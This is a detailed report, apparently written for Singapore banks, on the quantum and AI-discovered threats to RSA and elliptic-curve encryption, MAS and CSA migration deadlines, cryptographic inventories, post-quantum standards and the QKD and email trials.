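Cain and colleagues expected their machine to take ten to a hundred times longer to break RSA-2048. In February 2026 the company Iceberg Quantum also estimated that fewer than 100,000 qubits could break RSA-2048, using error correction that needs connections between distant qubits.

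Existing machines are far smaller. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, used 101 physical qubits to hold one logical qubit, which failed about once in 700 rounds of checks. In September 2025, a Caltech team trapped 6,100 atoms as qubits but did not run an error-corrected calculation on them. Quantinuum reported in November 2025 that its 98-qubit Helios machine had produced 48 error-corrected logical qubits, though with much less protection against errors than Shor's algorithm would need.

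Error rates are also part of the gap. Gidney's method needs roughly 1,400 logical qubits, and a week at one round of error correction per microsecond is about 600 billion rounds. Each logical qubit could therefore fail only about once in a million billion rounds. Willow's error rate roughly halved with each step up in the size of its error-correcting code. At that rate, by a rough calculation, each logical qubit would need 13,000 physical ones, or 18 million in total. Gidney's much lower figure depends on physical qubits that make fewer errors than Willow's.

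### Is five to ten years realistic?

Companies' published plans are roughly consistent with Chia's range. IBM aims to deliver a machine with 200 logical qubits in 2029 and one with 2,000 in 2033. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking elliptic-curve encryption takes about 1,200, so the 2033 machine would in principle be large enough, seven years after Chia spoke. It would still fall short of the 6.5 billion operations that Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 requires. IonQ has promised two million physical qubits by 2030, which would support the view that it could take less than five years. But companies also use these plans for sales, and none has built anything close to such a machine.

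Five to ten years is earlier than the typical independent expert expected in 2025. That year the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, asked 26 specialists how likely it was that a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 in a day. They chose bands of probability, which averaged 28% to 49% for the next ten years and 51% to 70% for the next 15. The ten-year range had risen from 19% to 34% a year earlier, but even its upper end made such a machine slightly less likely than not. The survey predates the 2026 estimates, which would probably have brought some answers forward.

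Sceptics point to how little quantum computers have factored. The largest number usually credited to Shor's algorithm is 21, and the researchers who factored it in 2012 simplified the calculation using what they already knew about the answer. In 2025 Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked such records by reproducing them with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that noise will prevent large quantum computers from working.

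Willow is evidence against Kalai's view because its errors fell as the code grew, although one logical qubit doesn't show what would happen with a thousand. The factoring record is a poor guide to progress. Even small numbers are hard to factor without error correction, but a machine with good error correction could go from factoring small numbers to breaking real keys fairly quickly. A bank that waits for someone to factor a 100-digit number might therefore have little time to act.

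A quantum computer able to break bank encryption in under five years seems unlikely but can't be ruled out. Keeping 26,000 trapped atoms working together for days is a much harder problem than the roughly fourfold increase from 6,100 atoms. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, has said that organisations can't excuse a missed deadline by arguing that such computers may never arrive.

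### What American officials disclosed in December 2026

Chia's range is an estimate of the years until a quantum computer exists. On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The joint statement, published by the NSA, America's codebreaking and communications security agency, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, saying the discoveries and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat". Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed a faster move, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

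None of the agencies named an algorithm. On 3 December, Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but wouldn't say whether it involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to use it and said the public need not worry about their bank accounts. Experts quoted the same day in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

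Two days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed the weaknesses and said that researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. They don't affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers on lattices. The companies are not disclosing their methods or when they found the flaws. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

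The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda has made the most detailed public guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, because the NSA tells operators in its guidance to look for every elliptic curve except two larger ones but doesn't single out RSA. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a new quantum method would pose little threat without a hardware breakthrough, and nobody has mentioned one.

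This reasoning is plausible but far from conclusive. The NSA doesn't currently approve any of the listed methods for national security systems, and its guidance doesn't describe them as broken (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), so the list may simply restate existing policy. Valsorda's better evidence is that the NSA now accepts, apparently to save time, a widely available connection method it had previously advised against.

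*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several other accounts, which are second-hand or conflicting. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was "broken". Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the warning.

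Cryptographers may call a curve "broken" even when no attack on it is practical. The best known attack on P-256 using ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and banks don't know whether anyone has found a faster one, or how much faster it would be. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a break, but at a trillion steps a second it would still last 40 billion years. An attack of 2⁷⁰ steps would take under 40 years at that speed, and a government with many such machines could finish much sooner.

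They may not find out soon. America's standards agency, NIST (2026), urged organisations to move to its post-quantum standards faster and reaffirmed its confidence in them, but didn't discuss the private findings. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for AI work on cryptography and a first look at the results. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. Soghoian argues that restricting research won't stop others from finding the same flaws, and warns that a panicked migration could take down important systems.

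If Valsorda is right, the five-to-ten-year range is too long for 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, which are among the most common, because an attacker wouldn't need a quantum computer to break them. A bank should use the range to plan for quantum attacks and keep a separate plan for replacing 256-bit curves at short notice.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

Attackers can copy encrypted traffic today as it passes through a network and store it until they have a quantum computer that can break the recorded key exchange. They could then recover the symmetric key and read the data. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

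A stolen one-time password is useless within minutes, so an attacker has no reason to store it for ten years. Identity documents, health details in insurance claims and records of a wealthy family's assets stay sensitive for much longer. The attacker also has to choose which sessions to decrypt, because modern connections create a new key for each one. One machine could decrypt only 73 sessions a year at five days per key, or more than 52,000 at ten minutes per key. An older system that protects every session with the same RSA key is much more exposed, because breaking that key lets the attacker decrypt all the recorded sessions.

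Post-quantum key exchange protects new traffic but not traffic an attacker has already copied. Martin reported that, according to Whitehouse, about 70% of Britain's internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. That figure covers internet traffic in general, and a bank's private links to its suppliers may well lag behind.

### Working out whether a bank is already late

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician who co-wrote the Global Risk Institute survey, proposed a test. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, moving to quantum-safe encryption takes y years, and a quantum computer able to break current encryption arrives in z years. If x + y is greater than z, some data will be exposed.

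If a bank's migration takes four years, about as long as MAS's end-of-decade aim allows, and its customer files must stay secret for seven, data it sends just before finishing must stay secret until 11 years after the migration starts.

| Machine arrives in | x + y − z | Recorded data at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 + 4 − 5 = 6 | Everything sent until migration ends, and in the two years before it began |
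| 10 years | 7 + 4 − 10 = 1 | Data sent in the last year of the migration |
| 15 years | 7 + 4 − 15 = −4 | None |

If the machine arrives in five years, even migrating immediately wouldn't protect recordings made in the previous two years. If it arrives in ten, finishing the migration in three years instead of four would remove the exposure. If it takes 15, the bank could wait four years to start and still be safe. The bank is therefore already late at both ends of Chia's main range, though by very different amounts.

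A bank's data doesn't all have to stay secret for the same length of time (x), and the bank doesn't have to upgrade every system at once, so it can first protect the connections that carry long-lived secrets. It also can't be sure of learning how long it has until a quantum computer can break its encryption (z), because a government that built one might keep it secret.

### Forged signatures follow a different clock

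To forge a payment signature, an attacker needs a working quantum computer while banks still accept the old signatures. Recording signatures today doesn't let the attacker forge past payments. For ordinary payment signatures, x (how long data must stay secret) therefore doesn't matter, and the bank is late only if y (the time it needs to migrate) is greater than z (the time until such a computer exists). If migration took four years and the computer arrived in five, the bank would finish a year before it arrived.

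Equipment that a bank can't easily update needs more time. Many devices check the signature on new firmware, their built-in software, with a key fixed in the hardware. The NSA warns that such devices may need costly replacement. If a bank buys a cash machine of this kind in 2027 and keeps it for ten years, a quantum computer able to forge signatures in 2034 would leave the machine open to forged updates for three years. Contracts that must remain provable for decades are also at risk, because once signatures can be forged, the old signature alone no longer proves who signed.

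Valsorda now treats signatures as urgent too. If ordinary computers can break 256-bit curves affordably, attackers could forge signatures made with those curves without waiting for a quantum computer.

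## Inventory, priorities and deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption

To replace RSA or elliptic curves, a bank first has to know everywhere it uses them. In February 2024, MAS asked institutions to start finding out but gave no deadline. In November 2026, it was consulting on dates.

### From advice to dates

MAS made the 2024 request in a circular of 20 February to the chief executives of all financial institutions, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes advisory on addressing cybersecurity risks associated with quantum* (2024). It suggested that they keep an inventory of cryptographic assets, identify the critical ones to migrate first, build technical skills, review internal policies and run trials (Reed Smith, 2024). It also suggested making senior managers and suppliers aware of the risk. All of these were measures to consider. Linklaters' *Managing Cybersecurity Risks Associated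 with Quantum* describes the circular as a supplement to MAS's existing Notices and Guidelines. Chia later said MAS would review how institutions managed their inventories and start working with them on roadmaps, TechNode Global reported.

In July 2026 Chia turned much of the same list into three steps with "progressive timelines": an inventory, an order for migrating systems, and the skills and governance to carry out the migration. MAS wants institutions to become quantum-resilient "before the end of this decade". The circular MAS proposed in November would add indicative milestones and completion dates. MAS does not appear to have issued the final version by 5 December, so the proposed dates can still change.

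A circular has no legal effect of its own, and the word "indicative" suggests that MAS will allow some latitude. *MAS Targets Quantum Resilience for FIs by End of Decade* (Ivezic, 2026) argues that supervisory expectations in Singapore are mandatory in practice. Ivezic runs a consultancy that sells help with quantum migration, but the argument is sound for a large bank, which must regularly explain itself to MAS's supervisors. Changes that MAS proposed in June to its Technology Risk Management Notices may also make the inventory a legal duty, though the migration milestones would still not be binding.

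Chia's phrase is also ambiguous by a year. The 2020s end on 31 December 2029, but many planners treat 2030 as the last year of the decade. Until the deadline is clarified in the final circular, planning for the earlier date is safer, and that date is barely three years away.

### What goes into the inventory

A cryptographic inventory records where and how a bank uses cryptography. A list of algorithms isn't enough, because the bank also needs to know what each one protects and who is able to change it. One entry might look like this:

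| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Nightly transfer of customer records to a backup site |
| Purpose | Agrees a secret key and proves the site's identity |
| Method | RSA, 2,048 bits |
| Location of the private key | A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys |
| Data and secrecy period | Identity documents, 20 years |
| Who can change it | The data-centre supplier, whose contract ends in June 2028 |
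| Owner at the bank | Head of data storage |
| Next natural opportunity | Certificate renewal in March 2027 |

No single tool will find all of a bank's vulnerable encryption. Network monitoring software can read the start of each connection, when two computers agree on which encryption methods to use. It will miss a connection that runs only once a quarter, and it can't detect how the bank protects stored files. It also records only the method the two computers chose, though the server may still accept an older one from any computer that requests it.

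A bank can search its source code to find cryptography in programs its own staff wrote. It can then use certificate records and the logs of hardware security modules to find keys that the code search and the network scan missed. The bank should compare the results, because a system that appears in the network scan but has no certificate on record probably has no owner either.

The worst gaps are in products the bank buys, such as payroll services, cloud email and cash machines, which all use public-key methods that the bank didn't choose and can't replace. Ivezic reports that many organisations don't know which outside services depend on RSA or elliptic curves. The bank can ask each important supplier which methods its product uses, when a replacement will ship, whether the replacement needs new hardware, and when the bank can test it. Some suppliers will take months to reply, so the bank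 should ask before it finishes its own search.

In a handbook released in July, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and two other government agencies, GovTech and IMDA, tell organisations to search their "crown jewels", or most critical systems, for vulnerable encryption before they try to list everything, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Singapore Tells Its Critical Infrastructure to Finish Quantum-Safe Migration by 2031*. A large bank could spend years on an inventory that included every printer.

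The handbook advises against RSA, elliptic curves and the related Diffie-Hellman method at every key size, so a bank can't solve the problem with longer keys. It also recommends 256-bit keys for symmetric encryption. Ivezic worries that a hurried reader will conclude that every 128-bit symmetric key must be replaced by the deadline. Replacing them all would be expensive, and quantum computers threaten symmetric keys less than the rest of the bank's encryption, so the inventory should mark them as a lower priority.

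December's American warning suggests a good test of a finished inventory. If someone publishes an attack on a particular elliptic curve, the security team should be able to list within a day every important system that uses that curve.

### Ranking three systems and working back from the deadline

The harm from a delay depends on how long the data has to stay secret and how easily an outsider can reach the system or record its traffic. Systems that are harder to change need an earlier start, and a bank that ranks them lower because of the difficulty will be left with all of them in the last year before the deadline.

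According to Ivezic, CSA accepts in its handbook that it is reasonable to doubt how much encrypted traffic is being recorded now, because intercepting everything and storing it for decades is costly. CSA expects well-resourced attackers to choose targets that stay valuable, such as identity and biometric data, legal archives, and the configuration and login traffic of critical infrastructure, all of which a large bank has. One of the handbook's worked examples is a wealth platform for family offices, which holds ownership records and trust documents that could embarrass a client decades later.

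As an example of the ranking, a hypothetical bank has three systems and a deadline of 31 December 2029. It wants to finish by 30 June that year to leave six months in reserve.

The payment gateway sends signed instructions to other institutions. Payment details lose most of their value within a few years, but anyone able to forge a signature could move money. Changing the gateway will take 33 months: six to design the change, 12 for suppliers to deliver the equipment, nine to test with other institutions, and six to run the old and new methods together before switching the old one off.

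The customer archive contains identity documents that must stay secret for 20 years. The bank encrypts the files with symmetric keys, which are fairly safe, but it copies new records to an outside data centre every night over a link that uses RSA. Replacing the link's key exchange takes six months. The bank also used RSA to protect the stored keys, and replacing that protection takes another nine months.

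The staff intranet holds telephone lists and canteen menus. Nobody outside the bank can reach it, and its supplier will include the change in an upgrade that takes four months.

| | Payment gateway | Customer archive | Staff intranet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy period | A few years | 20 years | Under a year |
| Exposure | Connects to other institutions | Nightly copies leave the bank | Internal only |
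| Main danger | Forged payments | Recording now, decryption later | Slight |
| Time needed | 33 months | 15 months | 4 months |
| Latest start to finish by June 2029 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2028 | 1 March 2029 |
| Best start | Immediately | Immediately, with the link first | With the supplier's next upgrade |

The gateway's latest start date has already passed. If work begins on 1 January 2027, it will finish at the end of September 2029 and use up half the reserve, even if no one makes a mistake.

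The bank could wait until April 2028 to start replacing the archive's link and still meet the deadline, but the delay would let an attacker record 15 more months of identity documents. Starting at once would end this exposure by the middle of 2027. The bank should therefore protect the archive first, even though the gateway is the more urgent engineering project.

The intranet can wait. But if staff log in to it through the same service engineers use to access the payment system, that login service needs its own entry in the inventory and a much higher rank.

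The gateway's schedule also depends on other institutions. If one bank changes its signatures on its own, nobody will accept its payments. All members of a shared system such as FAST therefore need a common date for accepting the new signatures and a later one for refusing the old. MAS and the payment system operators would have to set those dates, which may be the most useful thing MAS could add to its circular.

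### Who does the work

CSA's companion *Quantum-Safe Migration Handbook and Quantum Readiness Index* (2026) divides preparation into five domains and gives each a "no-regrets" first step, one worth taking however soon a quantum computer arrives. The steps are to search the most important systems for vulnerable encryption, work out which replacement methods would suit those systems and how much they would slow them down, name the person responsible for the outcome, brief senior leaders, and ask key suppliers for their plans.

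The owner needs authority over several departments, because a security manager who can only send them reminders won't finish on time. In the example above, the head of payments controls the gateway, the head of data storage controls the archive, and the purchasing department controls the contracts that both depend on.

Few banks need to employ cryptographers, since they should be installing standard methods rather than inventing their own. They need engineers who understand certificates and hardware security modules, testers who can rehearse a change with outside partners, and buyers who know what to ask for. The same people are often already handling the large number of security patches, and a bank that assigns them both jobs without adding staff can carry out only one.

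The readiness index lets an organisation score itself on ten objectives, from L0 ("not started") to L3. It is an easy way to start a conversation with the board. But a bank can raise its scores for governance and training without replacing any keys, so directors should also ask how many important connections still accept RSA or elliptic curves. Counting the connections that support a new method would be less useful, because many of them will still accept the old one.

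### What a bank under both MAS and CSA has to do

CSA has set its own dates for owners of critical information infrastructure. In October it added dates for other organisations exposed to quantum risk, according to *The quantum threat has a deadline. What should businesses protect first?* (Siak, 2026).

| | MAS, for financial institutions | CSA, for critical infrastructure | CSA, for other exposed organisations |
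|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Indicative milestones, under consultation | Submit by 31 March 2027 | Have one by the end of 2027 |
| New purchases | Nothing in Chia's outline | Quantum-safe or ready from 1 January 2028 | No date reported |
| Completion | Before the end of the decade | 31 December 2031 | 2035 |

CSA refers to its dates for infrastructure owners as requirements, but their legal basis is unclear. The handbook describes itself as neither mandatory nor prescriptive and uses "should" for the 2028 and 2031 dates. CSA normally binds owners through codes of practice or written directions, and by early August Ivezic had found no published instrument containing the three dates. An owner can ask CSA, but skipping the March submission while waiting for an answer would be reckless.

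For a bank that owns critical infrastructure, that submission is due first, in less than four months. The bank can use the same inventory for both regulators. The plan for CSA need only cover the designated systems, while MAS's expectations apply to the whole institution.

The purchasing rule affects contracts signed before 2028. A bank that orders a hardware security module in late 2027 and installs it the following spring could end up with equipment it isn't supposed to use. For this reason, Ivezic expects careful buyers to apply the rule from 2027. The contract should also define "ready". If a supplier promises quantum-safe support in a later update, the bank should require a delivery date, a demonstration and a right to a refund.

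MAS's completion date is the one that matters. It is one or two years earlier than CSA's for critical systems, depending on how MAS defines the decade, and at least five years earlier than CSA's for organisations outside critical infrastructure. The bank could leave its staff intranet until 2035 under CSA's timetable, but might have to finish it by 2029 under MAS's, unless "quantum resilience" allows some low-risk systems to remain. MAS needs a test as clear as the one CSA uses for its infrastructure deadline, which is that vulnerable cryptography is no longer in use.

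### Timetables in other countries

Banks in Singapore buy from the same suppliers as banks elsewhere, so foreign deadlines affect which products they can get. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counted 162 deadlines in 24 jurisdictions and found that regulators keep setting earlier dates.

| Authority | Whom it addresses | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | The financial sector | Critical systems in 2030 to 2032 |
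| United States | Federal agencies | Most important systems: key exchange by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031; everything by 2035 |
| European Union | Member states | Inventories begun by the end of 2026; high-risk uses by 2030; medium-risk by 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Organisations generally | Discovery by 2028; high-priority work by 2031; everything by 2035 |
| Switzerland | Financial institutions | A roadmap by the middle of 2027 |
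| Canada | Federal departments | A plan by April 2026; priority systems by the end of 2031 |

Ivezic's account of the MAS announcement gives the G7 and Swiss dates, and The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Timelines* gives the European ones. The Canadian government's dates are in the Cyber Centre's *Roadmap for the migration to post-quantum cryptography for the Government of Canada* (2025), which also requires departments to report their progress every year.

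The American deadlines come from a White House budget office memo of 24 June 2026, which Arqit's *Two clocks* summarises. They bind federal agencies, not private banks. The deadline for replacing key exchange is a year earlier than the one for signatures, which makes sense because traffic recorded now could be decrypted later.

Standards from NIST, the American standards agency, reach further because manufacturers all over the world follow them. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed advising against RSA-2048 after 2030 and banning it after 2035. Only the 2035 ban would have applied to P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve, because it is harder to break with an ordinary computer. If Valsorda's reading of the December disclosures is right, P-256 should instead be replaced before RSA-2048. The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026) reported that NIST had finalised its roadmap by late October, before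 the disclosures. A bank should follow the deadlines in the final version but set its own order within them.

Reports appear to differ on Britain's deadline for high-priority work. The Quantum Insider's *UK Sets Timeline, Road Map for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2025) gives 2031, and Martin gives the end of 2030. These are the same deadline if "by 2031" means before that year begins. The NCSC kept its timetable after the American disclosures. The agency's Ollie Whitehouse said the dates "aren't optional" and complained that some people had treated them as if they were.

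In September the G7 also issued a general call to action. Ivezic (2026), in *G7 PQC Call to Action*, described it as guidance, not regulation, and thought the most important part was its hint that governments might exclude unprepared suppliers from contracts. Such exclusions could help banks, which rarely have enough buying power on their own to change a large manufacturer's plans.

MAS's aim for critical systems is only slightly early compared with these timetables. India's national strategy proposes 2029 for critical infrastructure, and Australia recommends 2030 for organisations of all kinds. But the American, European and British timetables give less important systems until 2035, and Chia mentioned no later date for them. If the circular applies one date to everything, Singapore's banks will have among the most demanding schedules anywhere, mostly because less important systems, such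 as the intranet, will have the same deadline as critical ones.

### How far institutions have got

The best figures come from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which surveyed 60 institutions between November 2025 and January 2026. Ivezic reports that 72% had no quantum-safe measures planned or under way, although two-thirds expected the quantum threat to affect them directly within seven years. That is about 43 institutions with no measures and 40 that expected to be affected. If all 60 answered both questions, at least 23 expected to be affected but had no measures planned or under way.

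The survey is a year old, and FINMA has since recommended that institutions write roadmaps. The survey also doesn't weight institutions by size, so a few large banks with active programmes could hold most of the country's deposits. Ivezic supposes that MAS has seen a similar gap in Singapore. This is plausible, but MAS does not appear to have published any figures, although it said it would review institutions' inventories. Singapore's banks have had MAS's advice since 2024, and all three local banks have taken part in its quantum security trials. They may be ahead of the Swiss institutions, though a trial on one link is weak evidence about the thousands of others.

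Other surveys measure concern about quantum risks more than progress in addressing them. The security company Thales found that 61% of organisations named the future decryption of today's data as their leading quantum concern, according to Siak. Hong Kong's regulator has built a Quantum Preparedness Index to measure its banks' progress, with first results in July. MAS could build a similar index from the inventories it is about to ask for. If it published the share of institutions that have finished each step, without naming them, slow banks could see how they compare with the rest.

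### Whether an early deadline is worth the cost

The slow replacement of SHA-1, an old method of computing digital fingerprints, is a reason to start early. Ivezic points out that NIST began pushing organisations to drop SHA-1 in the mid-2000s and is still finishing, even though replacing it is a much simpler job because it doesn't change how computers exchange keys. Banks now have three to five years to remove vulnerable encryption methods they have been building into their systems for three decades.

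A deadline also gives suppliers a reason to act. A manufacturer can put off an upgrade that only one customer wants, but it has to respond when every bank in Singapore asks for it by the same date. The intermediate targets matter more than the final one, because with only a 2029 target, a bank could do nothing until 2028 and discover too late that its main supplier wasn't ready.

The cost of replacing vulnerable encryption is hard to judge because hardly anyone has published figures. CSA's handbook contains no benchmarks, not even a rough share of the security budget, an omission Ivezic calls hard to defend when owners must submit plans by March. A bank can estimate the cost of replacing equipment early. If it bought 50 hardware security modules in 2025 for S$60,000 each, expecting them to last ten years, and has to replace them in 2029, it loses six years of use from each, worth S$36,000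 a module or S$1.8 million in all. Some modules will need only new software, so the bank should check which ones before it budgets for replacements.

CSA offers a grant that covers up to 70% of the cost of a pilot, with priority for infrastructure owners, according to *Quantum-Safe Migration Pilots* (Ivezic, 2026). At the full rate, a bank would pay S$60,000 for a S$200,000 pilot. The grant is for trials, but the main expense comes after them.

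Suppliers' readiness is a stronger reason for caution. The basic standards for quantum-safe certificates appeared only in October 2025 and March 2026. Ivezic found support for them uneven in software libraries, certificate tools and hardware security modules, and official testing of complete security modules is a bottleneck. A bank that buys too early may have to buy again. It can reduce this risk by requiring cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one method with another without rebuilding the system. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), published the day after the American warning, urged organisations to make agility part of their migration because cryptography is changing faster than they are used to.

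Rushing the switch can also cause the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. If a bank moves 40 payment partners to new signatures over one weekend and three of them reject the signatures, some payments will fail until the bank switches back. Moving a few partners at a time is much safer but takes months, which is another reason to begin now.

MAS should probably keep the early date and allow exceptions. It could insist on that date for payment signatures and for links carrying data that must stay secret for years, and let a bank apply for more time elsewhere if it names an owner, a temporary safeguard and an expiry date. Ivezic would accept 80% migration by 2031 with the other 20% as documented exceptions, and considers that far better than a comfortable deadline that nobody prepares for. Whether 80% is enough depends on which systems are left, since a bank could migrate that many, including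 its intranet, and still be sending payments that an attacker could forge.

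## Choosing and testing quantum-safe replacements

MAS has tried two kinds of quantum-safe replacement. Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) replaces RSA and elliptic curves with algorithms that cryptographers believe a quantum computer can't break, and it runs on ordinary computers and networks. Quantum key distribution (QKD) sends secret keys as particles of light over special links. PQC is the only practical choice for nearly all of a bank's systems, because QKD can't sign a payment or reach a customer's phone.

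### How the American standards work

NIST published its first post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024. They include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which makes digital signatures. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) says that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM. ML-DSA is less common because key exchange was more urgent: attackers can record encrypted traffic now and could later decrypt it with a quantum computer.

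Both methods depend on lattice problems, and a toy version of the encryption shows the idea. Suppose the bank's secret is the numbers 3 and 5, and all totals wrap round at 100, so that 215 becomes 15. The bank publishes two equations about its secret, each with a small deliberate error:

- 20 × first + 31 × second = 16 (the true answer is 15)
- 42 × first + 13 × second = 92 (the true answer is 91)

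To send a 1, a customer's app adds the equations together to get 62 × first + 44 × second = 8, then adds 50 to the 8 and sends 62, 44 and 58. The bank calculates 62 × 3 + 44 × 5 = 406, which wraps round to 6. The difference between 58 and 6 is 52, which is close to 50, so the bank reads a 1. To send a 0, the app would leave out the 50, and the difference would be 2. A real system publishes many equations and the app combines them at random, so an eavesdropper can't tell whether it added the 50.

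Anyone could find the secret with school algebra if there were no errors, but each step of the algebra makes the errors larger until they hide the answer. An attacker could guess a secret made of two small numbers, but ML-KEM's has at least 512. Mathematicians picture the problem as a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The errors move a published point slightly off the grid, and the attacker must work out which grid point it came from. Nobody has found a repeating pattern in this problem that Shor's algorithm could use.

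For a secret of 768 numbers, a fully random set of equations needs a table of about 590,000 coefficients. ML-KEM-768, the middle of three strengths, builds its table from only 2,304 numbers by repeating them in a shifted pattern. The repetition makes the scheme much faster. Cryptographers call this a structured lattice, and the attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 exploits that structure.

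### What larger keys and signatures mean for payments

The new methods need more space than the old ones. Sizes here are in bytes.

| Method | Use | Public key | Encrypted secret or signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 (elliptic curve) | Key exchange | 32 | 32, a second public key |
| RSA-2048 | Both | About 256 | 256 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key exchange | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Key exchange | 1,568 | 1,568 |
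| P-256 (elliptic curve) | Signatures | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signatures | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signatures | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Signatures | 2,592 | 4,627 |

With ML-KEM-768, two computers exchange 2,272 bytes to agree on a key, instead of 64 with X25519, but that is still less than a small image on a web page. Signatures add up faster because every payment message may carry one. If a payment system signs five million messages a day, ML-DSA-65 signatures take up 16.5 gigabytes daily, compared with 0.3 for P-256. A modern network can easily carry that, but storing seven years of signatures would take about 42 terabytes instead of less than one.

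Fixed size limits are likely to cause more trouble than the total volume of data. If a message format reserves 512 bytes for a signature, no ML-DSA signature fits, and every institution on the system has to change the format at the same time. Chip cards commonly send about 250 bytes at a time to a terminal, so even the smallest ML-DSA signature would take ten exchanges while the customer waited.

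### The email trial with the Banque de France

MAS first tested PQC on email. Banque de France's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) describes how the two central banks sent each other signed and encrypted messages over the internet. Three users on each side used Microsoft Outlook with a plugin from the French company CryptoNext. The plugin combined RSA with Kyber and Dilithium, the designs NIST turned into ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

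The plugin signed each message with both RSA and Dilithium. It then encrypted the message with RSA and added a layer of Kyber encryption, so an eavesdropper would have to break both. The recipient's plugin removed the layers in reverse order and checked both signatures.

The teams tried eight scenarios. Six covered normal use, such as attachments and several recipients. The other two tested whether the plugin would warn a sender whose recipient had no certificate and whether it would detect a forged signature. The two banks successfully exchanged signed and encrypted emails, but other software caused problems. Mail servers and anti-malware tools could alter or block the unfamiliar format, and Outlook tried to process signatures before the plugin could. No standard existed for hybrid email, so the teams devised their own format.

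The Banque de France report concludes that the two institutions could quickly deploy such a system if the old algorithms suddenly failed. A test with six users is weak evidence for that. Each user's computer needed the plugin, the user's own keys and a certificate for every recipient. If 1,000 people at each institution wrote to all 1,000 at the other, each institution would have to import a million certificates by hand unless it automated the work.

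The report also suggests that longer keys may not matter much for email, but leaves their effect on high-volume payments to further research. France's central bank, the Banque de France, had already tried PQC on payments in 2023 with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The Banque de France announced that it has since tested PQC on regulatory file transfers.

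### How QKD detects an eavesdropper, and what it still needs

In the best-known form of QKD, the sender encodes each random bit in the polarisation of a photon, a particle of light, using one of two settings chosen at random. The receiver also picks one of the two settings at random for each photon. The receiver reads the correct bit if the settings match and a random bit if they differ. The two sides then announce their settings but not their bits, and keep only the bits for which the settings matched, about half of the total.

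An eavesdropper doesn't know the settings either, and measuring a photon with the wrong one alters it. Juniper Networks, an equipment maker, says this is why the devices can detect snooping. Someone who intercepted every photon and sent on replacements would cause errors in about a quarter of the kept bits. If the two sides compared 100 of those bits, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.75¹⁰⁰, about three in ten trillion.

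Real links have some errors even when nobody is eavesdropping. Singapore's Centre for Quantum Technologies (CQT) described a test between two data centres with an error rate of 1.9%. The devices treat the errors as caused by an eavesdropper, so they shorten the key to remove anything that person could have learned, and discard it if there are too many errors.

QKD alone does not verify who is at the other end. An intruder who cut the fibre and attached a QKD device to each end could agree one key with the bank and another with its data centre, and neither would notice a disturbance. The two sides therefore have to authenticate their messages with a secret they already share or with signatures such as ML-DSA.

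QKD also needs suitable fibre, and its range is limited because fibre absorbs photons. Alia, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran QKD for 45 days over 46 km of telecom fibre between two JPMorgan Chase data centres in Singapore. The link produced about 7,400 bits of key a second, enough for 29 keys of 256 bits. Those keys protected almost 100 gigabits of data a second, because in symmetric encryption one short key can protect a lot of data. The researchers isolated the equipment from other networks.

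Longer QKD routes need trusted nodes, which are secure buildings where equipment receives a key and passes it on. The node holds the key in readable form, so anyone who controls the node can steal the key. America's NSA advises against QKD for national security systems because of this risk, the special hardware and the lack of built-in authentication, according to *MAS and Partners Unveil QKD Sandbox Technical Report* (Ivezic, 2025). Britain's NCSC also recommends PQC as the main defence.

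### The QKD sandbox with four banks

MAS tested QKD with DBS and OCBC from September to November 2024, and with HSBC and UOB from January to March 2025. SPTel supplied the fibre network, and SpeQtral supplied the QKD technology. MAS and its partners published their findings on 29 September 2025.

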